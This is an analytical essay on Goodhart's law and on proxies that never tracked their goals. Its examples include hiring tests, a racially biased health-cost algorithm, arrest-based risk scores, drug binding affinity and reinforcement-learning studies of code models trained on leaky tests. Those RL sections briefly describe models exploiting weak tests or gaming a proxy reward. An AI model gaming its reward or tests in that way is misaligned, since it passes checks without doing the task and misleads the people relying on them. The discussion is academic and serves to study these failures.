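*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an essay from around 2019 on the forum LessWrong, argues that the regressional type is not an instance of Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect measure of basketball ability before anyone selects on it, and in the simple case it is no worse a measure among the very tall. Selecting on height therefore doesn't make a good measure stop being good, as Strathern's wording of the law requires, or make a regularity collapse, as Goodhart's wording requires.

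The essay then looks for a definition that would include regressional cases. The broader candidate says that attempts to optimize a goal through "an imperfect but correlated proxy" will often fail. The narrower one, which the essay favors, counts only failure beyond what the imperfect correlation would lead one to expect, so it excludes most regressional cases. Both definitions require the proxy to be correlated with the goal, so even the broader one excludes graphology.

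The essay concedes that the correlation coefficient usually falls when one looks only at high scorers. For example, if proxy and goal follow bell curves and correlate at 0.50 among all applicants, the correlation is only about 0.23 among the top tenth by score. However, an extra point on the test still predicts the same gain in performance. Whether the "statistical relationship" has collapsed therefore depends on whether one measures it by the correlation or by the predicted gain per point. The predicted gain seems the better guide, because narrowing the range of scores lowers the correlation for any imperfect proxy, however sound.

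The distribution of the noise also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise treats the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, the law holds only in a very weak form. If it follows a power law with thicker tails than the goal's, extreme discrepancies are common enough that the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy values, and maximizing the proxy harms the goal. The essay's objection therefore works for the model that Manheim and Garrabrant wrote down, but it fails for the same equation with such thick-tailed noise.

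### Is the assumption a mistake?

Manheim and Garrabrant classify the ways in which working proxies break, so they can reasonably assume that the proxy works at the start. They present their classification as an account of overoptimization, and a proxy can be overoptimized only if some amount of optimizing it helps. They also don't claim that the classification is complete. They repeat Garrabrant's phrase "(at least) four" and admit in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed.

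The complaint applies more strongly to how people use the classification. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), by Thomas and Uminsky, summarizes the four types and then treats a series of real-world problems with metrics as manifestations of Goodhart's law. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has a related category, "proxy gaming", for systems that exploit a proxy that "initially seems to correlate" with the ideal goal. A proxy can seem to correlate with a goal without doing so. In one case the paper discusses, the result was to perpetuate bias, which can happen even if the proxy never tracked the goal well.

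A formal definition can have the same effect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy. This assumes nothing about how the two are related, because any two quantities differ by something. The paper calls the result a "weak" Goodhart's law if proxy and goal do not remain correlated as the proxy rises. "Remain" suggests an earlier correlation, but the formal conditions concern only cases where the proxy is above some high value. Graphology would therefore apparently count as a weak Goodhart case, although no correlation had been lost.

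### Unsuitable data and incoherent goals

In *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), Manheim, who co-wrote the 2018 classification, gives four causes of failure in metrics. Two of them, imperfect correlation and the misuse of correlations in incentives, cover roughly the same ground as the 2018 types. The other two, unsuitable data and an unclear or incoherent goal, can each spoil a metric before anyone optimizes for it.

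Data are often unsuitable because people measure what is easy to collect. Nutrition researchers, for example, ask people what they eat, which is cheap but inaccurate. Manheim's remedy, measuring actual food intake or the micronutrients in people's bodies, replaces the proxy altogether. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index, a summary of how often other papers cite a scientist's work, as an "easily computable" measure of research contribution. Manheim thinks the availability of citation data largely dictated that choice.

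An incoherent goal is harder to repair. Manheim's example is a committee whose members want different things. If two members want exactly opposite outcomes, any metric that correlates at 0.3 with one member's goal correlates at −0.3 with the other's, so no metric can serve both. He observes that Goodhart and Campbell implicitly assumed a goal that is "both understood and coherent". Structured discussion can sometimes produce a compromise, but he thinks using an incoherent metric is often worse than doing nothing.

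Manheim also uses "valid" more strictly in 2023 than in 2018. The 2018 paper applied the word to a proxy that merely shared a cause with the goal. In 2023 he writes that validity requires a causal relationship, which is close to the definition Borsboom and colleagues proposed. By this standard, many causal Goodhart failures happen to proxies that were never valid, even though they correlated with the goal.

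### Open and closed proxy failure

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) propose a broader theory, which they aim to apply to proxy failure in economics, neuroscience and ecology alike. In their terms, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. The regulator need not be a person. In addiction, it is the part of the brain that prioritizes behavior. Dopamine signals are its proxy for value, and drugs raise those signals without their usual link to well-being.

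Pressure toward failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well. John and colleagues distinguish actions that help only the goal, actions that help both, and actions that help only the proxy. A reward for the proxy is meant to encourage actions that help both, but agents tend to drift toward those that help only the proxy, which are often easier. This failure is a matter of degree, and competition or oversight can limit it. If a proxy is unrelated to its goal, so that no action helps both, agents have no such actions to drift away from.

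The paper's opening case does not clearly involve a measure that tracked its goal before it was rewarded. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the rat population by paying for dead rats, and later for rat tails. Residents delivered more and more corpses, but the population in the sewers seemed unaffected. Tailless rats then appeared in the streets, and some people bred rats for the bounty. The breeding was plainly a response to the reward. But officials began counting delivered corpses only when they introduced the bounty, so there was no earlier period when the count tracked the population. They reasonably expected it to, because each rat killed reduces the population by one.

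*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 20 commentaries, several of which described proxies that were poor from the start. In reply, John and colleagues distinguished closed proxy failure, in which optimization makes a proxy worse, from open proxy failure, in which a proxy is poor for reasons outside the optimization process. They acknowledged that their original definition covered only the closed kind.

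Open failure resembles the case of an initially invalid proxy but is a wider category. John and colleagues say that relying more on the proxy may help in open failure, whereas in closed failure it tends to make things worse. One of their examples is quotas for women or ethnic minorities in positions of power. A commentator had argued that quotas leave most sexism and racism untouched, and John and colleagues reply that this may be a reason to apply quotas more widely. Relying more on a proxy makes sense only if it captures part of the goal, which handwriting does not.

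The label also depends on whose goal is in question. John and colleagues classify the poor psychological tests that Higgins and colleagues describe as open failure, because the underlying traits are hard to observe and the pursuit of understanding did not spoil the tests. They add that if the goal is to communicate valid measurements, proxy pruning by researchers who compete for journal space would make the same case a closed failure. Both labels can apply, since a test may have measured its trait badly from the start while journals made it less likely that anyone would replace it.

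### Goals too abstract to track

Among the commentators, the social psychologist Fernández-Dols blamed goals rather than proxies. Ideals such as liberty and justice are so abstract that no particular standard can translate them correctly. On this view, the rat count in Hanoi was a detail of the impossible project of recreating France in Vietnam. Proxies for such goals give people an illusion of accomplishment, which can sustain an institution for a long time whether or not the goal comes any closer.

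John and colleagues accept that proxies for abstract goals will always be imperfect and that some goals, including the colonial one, deserve to be abandoned. But they think it goes too far to conclude that the goals are the problem. A proxy can make an institution look legitimate and still approximate a worthwhile ideal, so the task is to find out where it provides only the appearance of legitimacy.

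Besides a starting correlation, Manheim and Garrabrant's four-way classification makes a more basic assumption, that a goal function assigns a number to every possible state of the world. If Fernández-Dols is right and there is no fact about how just each possible society is, no such function exists for justice, and a proxy's correlation with justice is undefined rather than zero. It would then be wrong to say either that the proxy never tracked justice or that it stopped tracking it.

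The objection is probably too strong for most abstract goals, because people who cannot rank every society by justice can still agree on many comparisons. Nearly everyone thinks that convicting a person known to be innocent is less just than acquitting them. A court that used its conviction rate as a proxy for justice would get that comparison backwards, and critics could show this without a complete theory of justice. They could not appeal to shared judgments in the same way to decide between two sentencing policies that reasonable people rank differently.

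## What optimizing a proxy with no signal does

When a goal does have a definite value in each case, a short calculation gives the result of selecting on a proxy that carries no information about it. Let the goal G and the proxy M both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. If they are jointly normal, G equals ρM plus noise that averages zero and is independent of M, so a case with proxy value m has an expected goal value of ρm. Someone who admits only cases above a threshold c can therefore expect ρ times the average proxy value of the admitted cases:

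E[G | M > c] = ρ × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

Here φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c and Φ(c) is the share of cases below c. The fraction is the average of M above the threshold, which is the Z in Schmidt and Hunter's hiring formula. For the top 1%, c is 2.33 and the fraction is 0.0267 / 0.01, or 2.67.

| Share admitted | Average proxy value | Expected goal, ρ = 0.6 | Expected goal, ρ = 0 | Expected goal, ρ = −0.3 |
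|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0 | −0.53 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.02 | 0 | −1.01 |

At ρ = 0, the admitted cases are a random sample with respect to the goal, however strict the threshold. At ρ = −0.3, choosing at random works better than choosing high scorers, and choosing the lowest 1% does even better, with an average goal value of +0.80. A negatively correlated proxy is still informative once someone notices the sign.

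The regressional model cannot produce the last two columns. Its proxy contains the goal, so the correlation between the two approaches zero as the noise grows but never reaches it. If G and M are unrelated, the discrepancy M − G contains the goal with a minus sign, so it correlates with the goal at −0.71 and is not independent noise.

### Three curves

At ρ = 0.6, the goal keeps rising as selection tightens, but by smaller amounts. Going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 0.55, and going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% adds 0.42. The gains shrink because extreme cases are rare, not because the proxy gets worse.

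In a Goodhart failure where pressure eventually does harm, the goal rises and then falls. A simple example is

G = M − M²/4

The slope of the goal with respect to the proxy, M, is 1 − M/2. At M = 0 the slope is 1, so a small increase in the proxy brings almost as large an increase in the goal. The goal peaks at 1 when M = 2, returns to 0 at M = 4, and falls to −3 at M = 6. If M has passed 2, lowering it to 2 brings the goal back to its peak.

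If the curve is flat or falling from the first step, there is no such point to go back to, and it is best not to optimize the proxy at all.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains these curves geometrically. It treats each reward function as a direction in a space of possible behaviors, and training as movement in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, and training starts away from the edge of the space, training always raises the true reward at first. The true reward can fall later, when training reaches the edge and has to turn along it. At exactly 90 degrees, early training leaves the true reward unchanged, and at wider angles it lowers it.

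The paper reports a drop in true reward in 19.3% of its experiments, which used small simulated environments such as grids and trees. The drop is the difference between the highest true reward reached at any level of pressure and the true reward at full pressure. A proxy that did harm from the outset would also produce a drop, since the true reward would be highest at the start, so a drop alone is not evidence that the proxy ever helped. The paper's rule for stopping early prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires an upper bound on the angle, so its user must already know roughly how good the proxy is.

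### Training on an uninformative reward

Training changes the system itself, which raises the question of whether a meaningless reward does more damage than selection on a meaningless score. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study this in language models trained to write programs, with automated tests supplying the reward. They measure the tests' accuracy with Youden's index, J, the share of correct solutions that pass minus the share of wrong solutions that pass. J is 1 for perfect tests and 0 when correct and wrong solutions pass equally often.

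Let p be the probability that the model produces a wrong solution. For a common training method that reinforces answers scoring above the average of their group, Rad and colleagues derive

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. Wrong solutions die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero there is only drift, with no systematic change in either direction. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with artificial noise in the rewards, its accuracy on new problems rose for positive J and fell for negative J. Tests that pass 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones have a J of 0.3, so by this account they slow learning without reversing it.

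J always has the same sign as the correlation between passing and being correct. For an initially invalid proxy, J starts at or below zero. In a Goodhart failure, it starts above zero and training pushes it down, perhaps because the model learns to produce a kind of wrong solution that the tests accept. The model can't exploit artificial noise at a fixed level in this way, so these experiments are better evidence about the starting value of J than about how it might change during training.

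### When the goal is observed late or noisily

The curve would be useful for diagnosis if people could see it while optimizing. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers a modest strategy in which people optimize the best proxy they have, watch whether the goal is improving, and stop if it gets worse. This assumes they can see at least the curve's direction, but Neth concedes that even the direction is hard to know when effects are delayed or when other events move the goal at the same time.

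Suppose an organization raises a proxy M from 0 by 0.5 a month, and the goal G equals M − M²/4. The organization learns the value of G six months late. G peaks in month 4, but the reported values of G keep rising until month 10. By then M is 5 and G is −1.25, below its starting value of 0.

Noise makes it hard to distinguish a flat curve from one that rises slowly. An employer who hires the top tenth on a test with a correlation of 0.1 should gain about 0.18 standard deviations of performance. If performance ratings contain as much noise as real variation, the average for 25 hires has a standard error of about 0.28, and the measured gain could easily be negative. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 800 hires. A test with no signal will appear to help about half the time.

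A record that starts too late leads to a different mistake. On the same curve, someone whose data begin at M = 2 sees the goal fall from the first step and may conclude that the proxy never worked. Only observations from before the proxy was optimized, or from cases where it wasn't, can show whether it ever did.

An average can also hide tasks on which the proxy carries little signal. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on real test suites that accepted too many wrong programs but still had a positive J. As the theory predicts, wrong answers did not become more common in any of the three model families. Yet close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks. On those tasks, the reward may have been much less informative than the overall curve suggested.

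### Strong, weak and benign cases

Some theorists try to predict the later part of the curve from the discrepancy between proxy and goal, especially from how often it takes extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal and examines how the correlation between proxy and goal changes among the highest-scoring cases as selection tightens. The paper calls the result weak if that correlation approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative.

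In two of its examples, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential discrepancy, the goal rises and then levels off. With a power-law discrepancy, which has thicker tails, the goal rises, falls sharply, and ends at the average it would have had with no selection. Since the goal cannot exceed 1, extremely high proxy values must come from the discrepancy, which carries no information about the goal. In the power-law case, selecting for ever higher proxy values eventually does no better than selecting on a proxy that never tracked the goal.

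A high starting correlation (ρ) gives little protection against thick tails. By the paper's rough guide for such cases, admitting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At ρ = 0.9, that threshold is about half of all cases, and safely admitting only the top 1% would require a ρ of 0.99995. In the paper's simulation of a recommender system, the proxy underestimated how addictive the content was to the user but still correlated with the goal at 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version with the highest proxy value scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

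*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption of independence and gives more weight to the expected value of the goal.

| Case | Correlation among selected cases | Expected goal under growing pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | approaches zero | still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | no condition | stays below some level short of its maximum |
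| Strong | no condition | approaches its minimum |

None of these definitions requires the proxy to correlate with the goal at the start. A proxy with ρ = 0 and a normally distributed goal therefore counts as weak, because the expected goal stays at 0, and one with ρ = −0.3 counts as strong. Graphology is a weak case only if its true correlation is exactly zero. If the correlation is 0.02 and handwriting scores and performance are normally distributed, it is a benign case, because expected performance rises without limit as handwriting scores rise. But an employer would need applicants averaging 50 standard deviations above the mean in handwriting to gain one standard deviation of performance.

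The paper's theorem about when optimizing a proxy still maximizes the goal covers fewer cases than the paper's definitions do. It assumes normal distributions and a goal with more variance than the discrepancy between proxy and goal. The covariance between proxy and goal equals the goal's variance plus the goal's covariance with the discrepancy. When the goal has the larger variance, the second term cannot be negative enough to cancel the first, so the proxy and goal must be positively correlated before optimization starts.

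The strong category includes both proxies that were invalid from the start and proxies that worked and then failed, without distinguishing them. Both occur in the paper's own example, where the discrepancy tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. With the tail parameter at 3.5, the covariance between proxy and goal starts out positive if the discrepancy's scale is below 2.4 and negative if it is above, but the goal approaches its minimum in both cases.

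Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance how far a proxy for human preferences can be optimized before it fails. They reason that the goal has no mathematical expression, so the distribution of extreme gaps between proxy and goal is also unknown. They conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a limit on optimization. Their argument about extreme cases is plausible, though the theorems they rely on cover only particular distributions. That argument matters less for a proxy that was invalid from the start, because there is no range over which optimizing it helps. Comparing such a proxy with a decent criterion in ordinary cases can reveal that the two are uncorrelated, without any information about the extremes.

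### Proxies that omit part of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives the fall from limited resources instead of tails. In its model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but an AI system optimizes a proxy that covers only some of them. One example is a content platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

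Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7. Utility is then 16. Shifting resources toward the proxy at first raises utility, which reaches 20 when all four attributes equal 5. Shifting all the resources lowers utility to 14.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero. If all four attributes had started at 5, any shift toward the proxy would have lowered utility. The usefulness of a proxy that contains part of the goal can therefore depend on where the optimization starts.

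Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could take resources from it and raise the proxy further. They also prove that the loss of utility can be arbitrarily large under a condition that Neth calls Compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded.

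Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. Take two nonnegative attributes x and y, with utility x + y and the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing the proxy, x alone, gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if both attributes start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether people end up worse off. The theorem guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can clearly fail under such functions too.

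Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that the best feasible states all have some omitted attribute above its minimum, which guarantees that maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. This guarantees that full optimization makes things worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds in the example that starts from 3 of each and fails in the one that starts from 2. These conditions explain proxy failure better because they compare outcomes people actually face. But they still describe only the end of the process, so they don't show whether the goal rises first or falls immediately.

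Optimizing a proxy with no signal can also do harm in this model, because the proof about omitted attributes holds even if nobody values what the proxy measures. Suppose the goal is x alone, the proxy is y alone, and both start at 2. Spare resources allow y to rise to 4 without affecting x. Raising y further requires lowering x, which reaches 0 by the time y reaches 4.25. Since y was never informative about x, a late fall in the goal can come from competition for resources as well as from the loss of a useful correlation.

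### The costs

If resources are not a constraint, selecting on a proxy with no signal leaves the expected goal unchanged but wastes effort. An employer who hires one applicant in a hundred by handwriting assesses a hundred people to get someone no better, on average, than the first to apply. Using a work-sample test with a validity of 0.33 on the same pool would have raised expected performance by 0.88 standard deviations. Neth suggests comparing this kind of loss, the gap between the best achievable outcome and the outcome from using the proxy, with the cost of measuring the goal properly.

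Selection also changes everything else that correlates with the proxy, and the same formula gives the size of the change. If neat handwriting correlated at 0.3 with parental income, the 1% of applicants with the neatest handwriting would have parents whose income averaged 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. The employer would unintentionally favor applicants from richer families and get no better work.

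False confidence makes these losses likely to continue. The average proxy value of the top 1% is 2.67 whether ρ is 0.6, 0 or −0.3. An employer who judges the hiring process by the scores of the people it selects will see the same apparent success in all three cases, and will have little reason to pay to measure the criterion, which could tell the cases apart.

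## When a convenient quantity replaces the intended one

An organization can adopt a proxy that is invalid from the start when it finds no data on its goal and uses whatever someone has already recorded. Managers may then forget, as Manheim notes, that the measure is an imperfect proxy, and treat it as the goal. The best-documented case is an American health-care algorithm, because the researchers who studied it had records of both the convenient quantity and the intended one.

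### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial prediction software to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used products at a large academic hospital, mainly using data from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year to calculate a risk score for the next. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors to consider for enrollment.

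The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care. Insurance claims don't measure need, so the developer trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs. In machine learning, the outcome a model learns to predict is called its label. Cost was a reasonable label, since sicker people usually cost more and the program was partly meant to save money. It was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

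The software did not use race as an input, and it treated Black and White patients almost equally when judged by cost. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of risk scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with health records and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. The difference in blood pressure alone implied 7.6 percent higher mortality for Black patients, and the difference in blood sugar implied 30 percent higher mortality.

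The two results are compatible because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and discrimination in the doctor-patient relationship. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

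In a simplified version, a White patient's cost is k × need and a Black patient's cost is k × need − g, where k is the cost of one unit of need and g is the spending gap. If a White patient and a Black patient have the same predicted cost, the Black patient's need is greater by g/k. Better cost prediction can't remove this difference, because even a perfect prediction would reproduce it.

### How much of the goal cost captured

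Cost was only partly invalid as a proxy for need. To show this, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, each with a different label, and tested them on the rest. They then looked at the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
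| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A random 3 percent of patients would have about 3 percent of the chronic conditions. The 3 percent ranked highest by predicted cost have 10.5 percent, and the 3 percent ranked highest by predicted conditions have 14.8 percent, so the cost model achieves almost two-thirds of the conditions model's improvement over chance. But predicting conditions instead of cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group.

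A high overall correlation can hide a failure like this. Suppose cost equals need plus noise of the same variance, which gives a correlation of 0.71. Lowering the costs of 12 percent of patients, roughly the Black share of this sample, by half a standard deviation of need, without changing their need, only reduces the overall correlation to 0.70. Finding the problem requires comparing need between these patients and the rest at equal scores.

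The study's most quoted figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. It comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The swaps used data on patients' actual health, which no program has in advance, so the 26.7 percent in the table is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

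Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each band of risk scores, the share would have been 18.3 percent. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. When they published, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better version for a later release.

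The health records are also a proxy. Patients get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor, and the study found that Black patients made fewer outpatient visits despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the real gap was larger than the measured one, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate their needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues describe no patient, doctor or insurer who changed spending to change a score, and they write that researchers had known about the lower spending on Black patients for at least two decades. The harm also appears without strong selection, since Black patients were sicker than White patients at every level of the score. A lower threshold would have admitted more people from both groups, but equal scores would still not have meant equal need. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked whether the care program had changed patients' health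 enough to distort the comparison, and ruled out a large effect.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Courts in the United States use similar software to decide whom to release before trial. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe the intended quantity as the risk that a defendant will commit a crime or fail to appear in court. Courts know who fails to appear, but nobody has a complete record of crimes. Developers therefore use arrests or crime reports as the label, so a model may predict arrests well without being good at predicting crimes.

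Wrongful arrests aside, people are arrested only if they commit an offense and the police notice it and act. Suppose 20 percent of the people in each of two neighborhoods commit an offense, and police arrest a quarter of the offenders in one and half in the other. The arrest rates are then 5 and 10 percent. A model trained on arrests would rate people in the second neighborhood as twice as dangerous, although the same share of people offend in both. Wang and colleagues expect this kind of error to count against Black defendants, because police watch Black neighborhoods more closely.

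Arrests probably carry some information about offending too, so this is another case of partial invalidity. The invalidity is harder to measure here than in the health case because researchers have no equivalent of a blood test. Surveys that ask people about their own offenses could help, but respondents may not answer honestly. Without an independent measure of offending, a developer can report how accurately the model predicts arrests but not how accurately it predicts crime.

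It is less clear for arrests than for health costs whether anyone optimized the measure first. Wang and colleagues mention that police may want to maximize speeding tickets while the public wants safer roads. A force that rewards officers for arrests could distort the records long before a developer uses them, which would be a Goodhart failure within the police force. But the example of the two neighborhoods requires only different chances of arrest, not an incentive to make arrests, and defendants can hardly improve their scores by exploiting a difference in policing.

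### The critique of predictive optimization

Both algorithms are examples of what Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization, in which an organization uses machine learning to predict a person's future and makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and chose eight especially consequential ones as case studies. They identified seven recurring shortcomings and found at least partial evidence of each in all eight cases.

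One shortcoming of predictive models is "target-construct mismatch", in which a model predicts a convenient quantity instead of the intended one. This can arise because nobody can observe the intended quantity, or because developers want something different from what the public wants, have not defined what they want, or want several things that no single variable captures. Employers, for instance, want to predict good work, but their models predict sales for sales representatives, one-year retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. Sales figures don't measure whether someone is polite to customers or helps colleagues.

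Wang and colleagues list Goodhart's law separately, as the failure to allow for people's strategic behavior. Their example contains both failures. The fictional state of West Dakota drops its minimum driving age and instead licenses teenagers whom a model rates as unlikely to have an accident. Because accidents are rare, the developers train the model on speeding violations, making this substitution before anyone has seen a score. Home address turns out to predict risk, and families then move to wealthier neighborhoods to get a better score, which is a Goodhart failure. The state could discourage such moves by keeping the model secret, but the model would still predict speeding violations rather than accidents.

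Social scientists have always used imperfect proxies, but Wang and colleagues argue that researchers mostly study groups, whereas these systems make decisions about individuals, for whom an error can matter far more. That distinction matters for random errors, which average out in a large group. The spending gap in the health data does not average out, so it would mislead a researcher who used costs to compare the health of Black and White populations, just as it misled the hospital.

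They also conclude that it is hard to escape their objections by redesigning a system. For target-construct mismatch, the health case is evidence against the strong form of this claim, because changing the label removed most of the measured bias while the rest of the model stayed the same. Obermeyer and colleagues call label biases fixable. But their repair depended on having health records to compare with costs, and a court has no such records of crime. The critique therefore seems strongest where no available data set contains the intended quantity.

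Coston and Kawakami (2022) connect the problem more directly to measurement theory. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* translates concepts such as construct validity into questions an agency can ask before building a model, including whether the prediction task is legitimate at all. Wang and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is not harmful. Their 2023 draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version makes the narrower claim that it fails "on its own terms". Wang and all three coauthors then joined a larger group to write *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which shifts the focus from the accuracy of predictions to the effects of acting on them.

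### Binding affinity in place of benefit to patients

Drug developers cannot try thousands of compounds on patients. In target-based drug discovery, they instead choose a protein that they believe is involved in a disease and use test-tube measurements to find compounds with a high binding affinity for it, meaning that they bind to it tightly. Developers of antipsychotics, for example, compare candidates by how well they bind to particular dopamine receptors. In the older approach, phenotypic discovery, developers select compounds by their visible effects on cells, animals or people.

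*Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) traced the origins of all approved drugs through about 32,000 articles and patents, some of them 150 years old. Only 9.4 percent of the small-molecule drugs came from target-based assays, although this approach has dominated the industry for decades. Sadri adds that even these drugs do not work solely through their intended targets. This is plausible, since *Novel Computational Approach to Predict Off-Target Interactions for Small Molecules* cites findings that small-molecule drugs bind on average to at least 6 to 11 other targets.

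The 9.4 percent is weaker evidence about affinity than it appears. It is a share of all approved drugs, including those that predate target-based methods, and it does not show how often high-affinity compounds help patients. A count limited to newer drugs gives a very different result. Of the 113 first-in-class drugs that American regulators approved from 1999 to 2013, 78 came from target-based approaches, 45 of them small molecules. Only eight came from phenotypic screening of large collections of compounds. Neither count gives a success rate. Project Syndicate's *Old Methods for New Drugs* argues for judging the number of target-based successes against the industry's strong bias toward that method. A fair comparison requires knowing how many projects failed under each approach.

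*AI approaches for the discovery and validation of drug targets* also defends the shift to targets, saying it made discovery much more efficient, but acknowledges that most discoveries to date began with a compound's visible effects. *The Affinity Advantage* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that a drug must bind to something before it can act, and that tighter binding, or higher affinity, can allow a lower and safer dose. It reports a reasonable correlation between affinity in a test tube and potency in cells, but concedes that affinity only partly addresses whether the chosen target matters in the disease.

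That concession covers the step that mostly determines how useful the proxy is. If affinity helps patients only through its effect in cells, and both relationships are linear, the correlation between affinity and benefit is the product of the correlations for the two steps. If the first is 0.7 and the second is 0.1, the product is 0.07. Raising the first to 1 would increase the product only to 0.1.

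Unlike health costs or arrests, affinity has been deliberately optimized for as long as it has been used to select compounds, so some of its failures may be Goodhart failures. Chemists can raise affinity by adding water-repellent groups to a molecule, but this can make the molecule a worse drug, so *The Affinity Advantage* recommends optimizing affinity without always maximizing it. Earlier drug hunters such as Gertrude Elion and George Hitchings also used affinity, but they based the final choice on a compound's visible effects. In many projects, later developers dropped that check and relied more on affinity, but this is not evidence that affinity was ever a good enough proxy to use alone.

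If a drug's target plays no part in the disease, a compound's affinity for that target was never evidence that the compound would help patients. Affinity is still useful, as its defenders argue, because researchers can use a compound that binds tightly and selectively to test the target itself. If the compound blocks the protein in a realistic model of the disease and nothing improves, the developers have reason to abandon the target instead of looking for a compound that binds even more tightly.

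## Inference tests that could be passed without inference

The developers of the health-care and arrest models reused records that others had kept for other purposes. But a measure can be invalid from the start even when researchers collect data specifically to measure their goal. A well-studied example comes from natural language inference, a task in which an AI system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows, "The pets are sitting on a couch" conflicts, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

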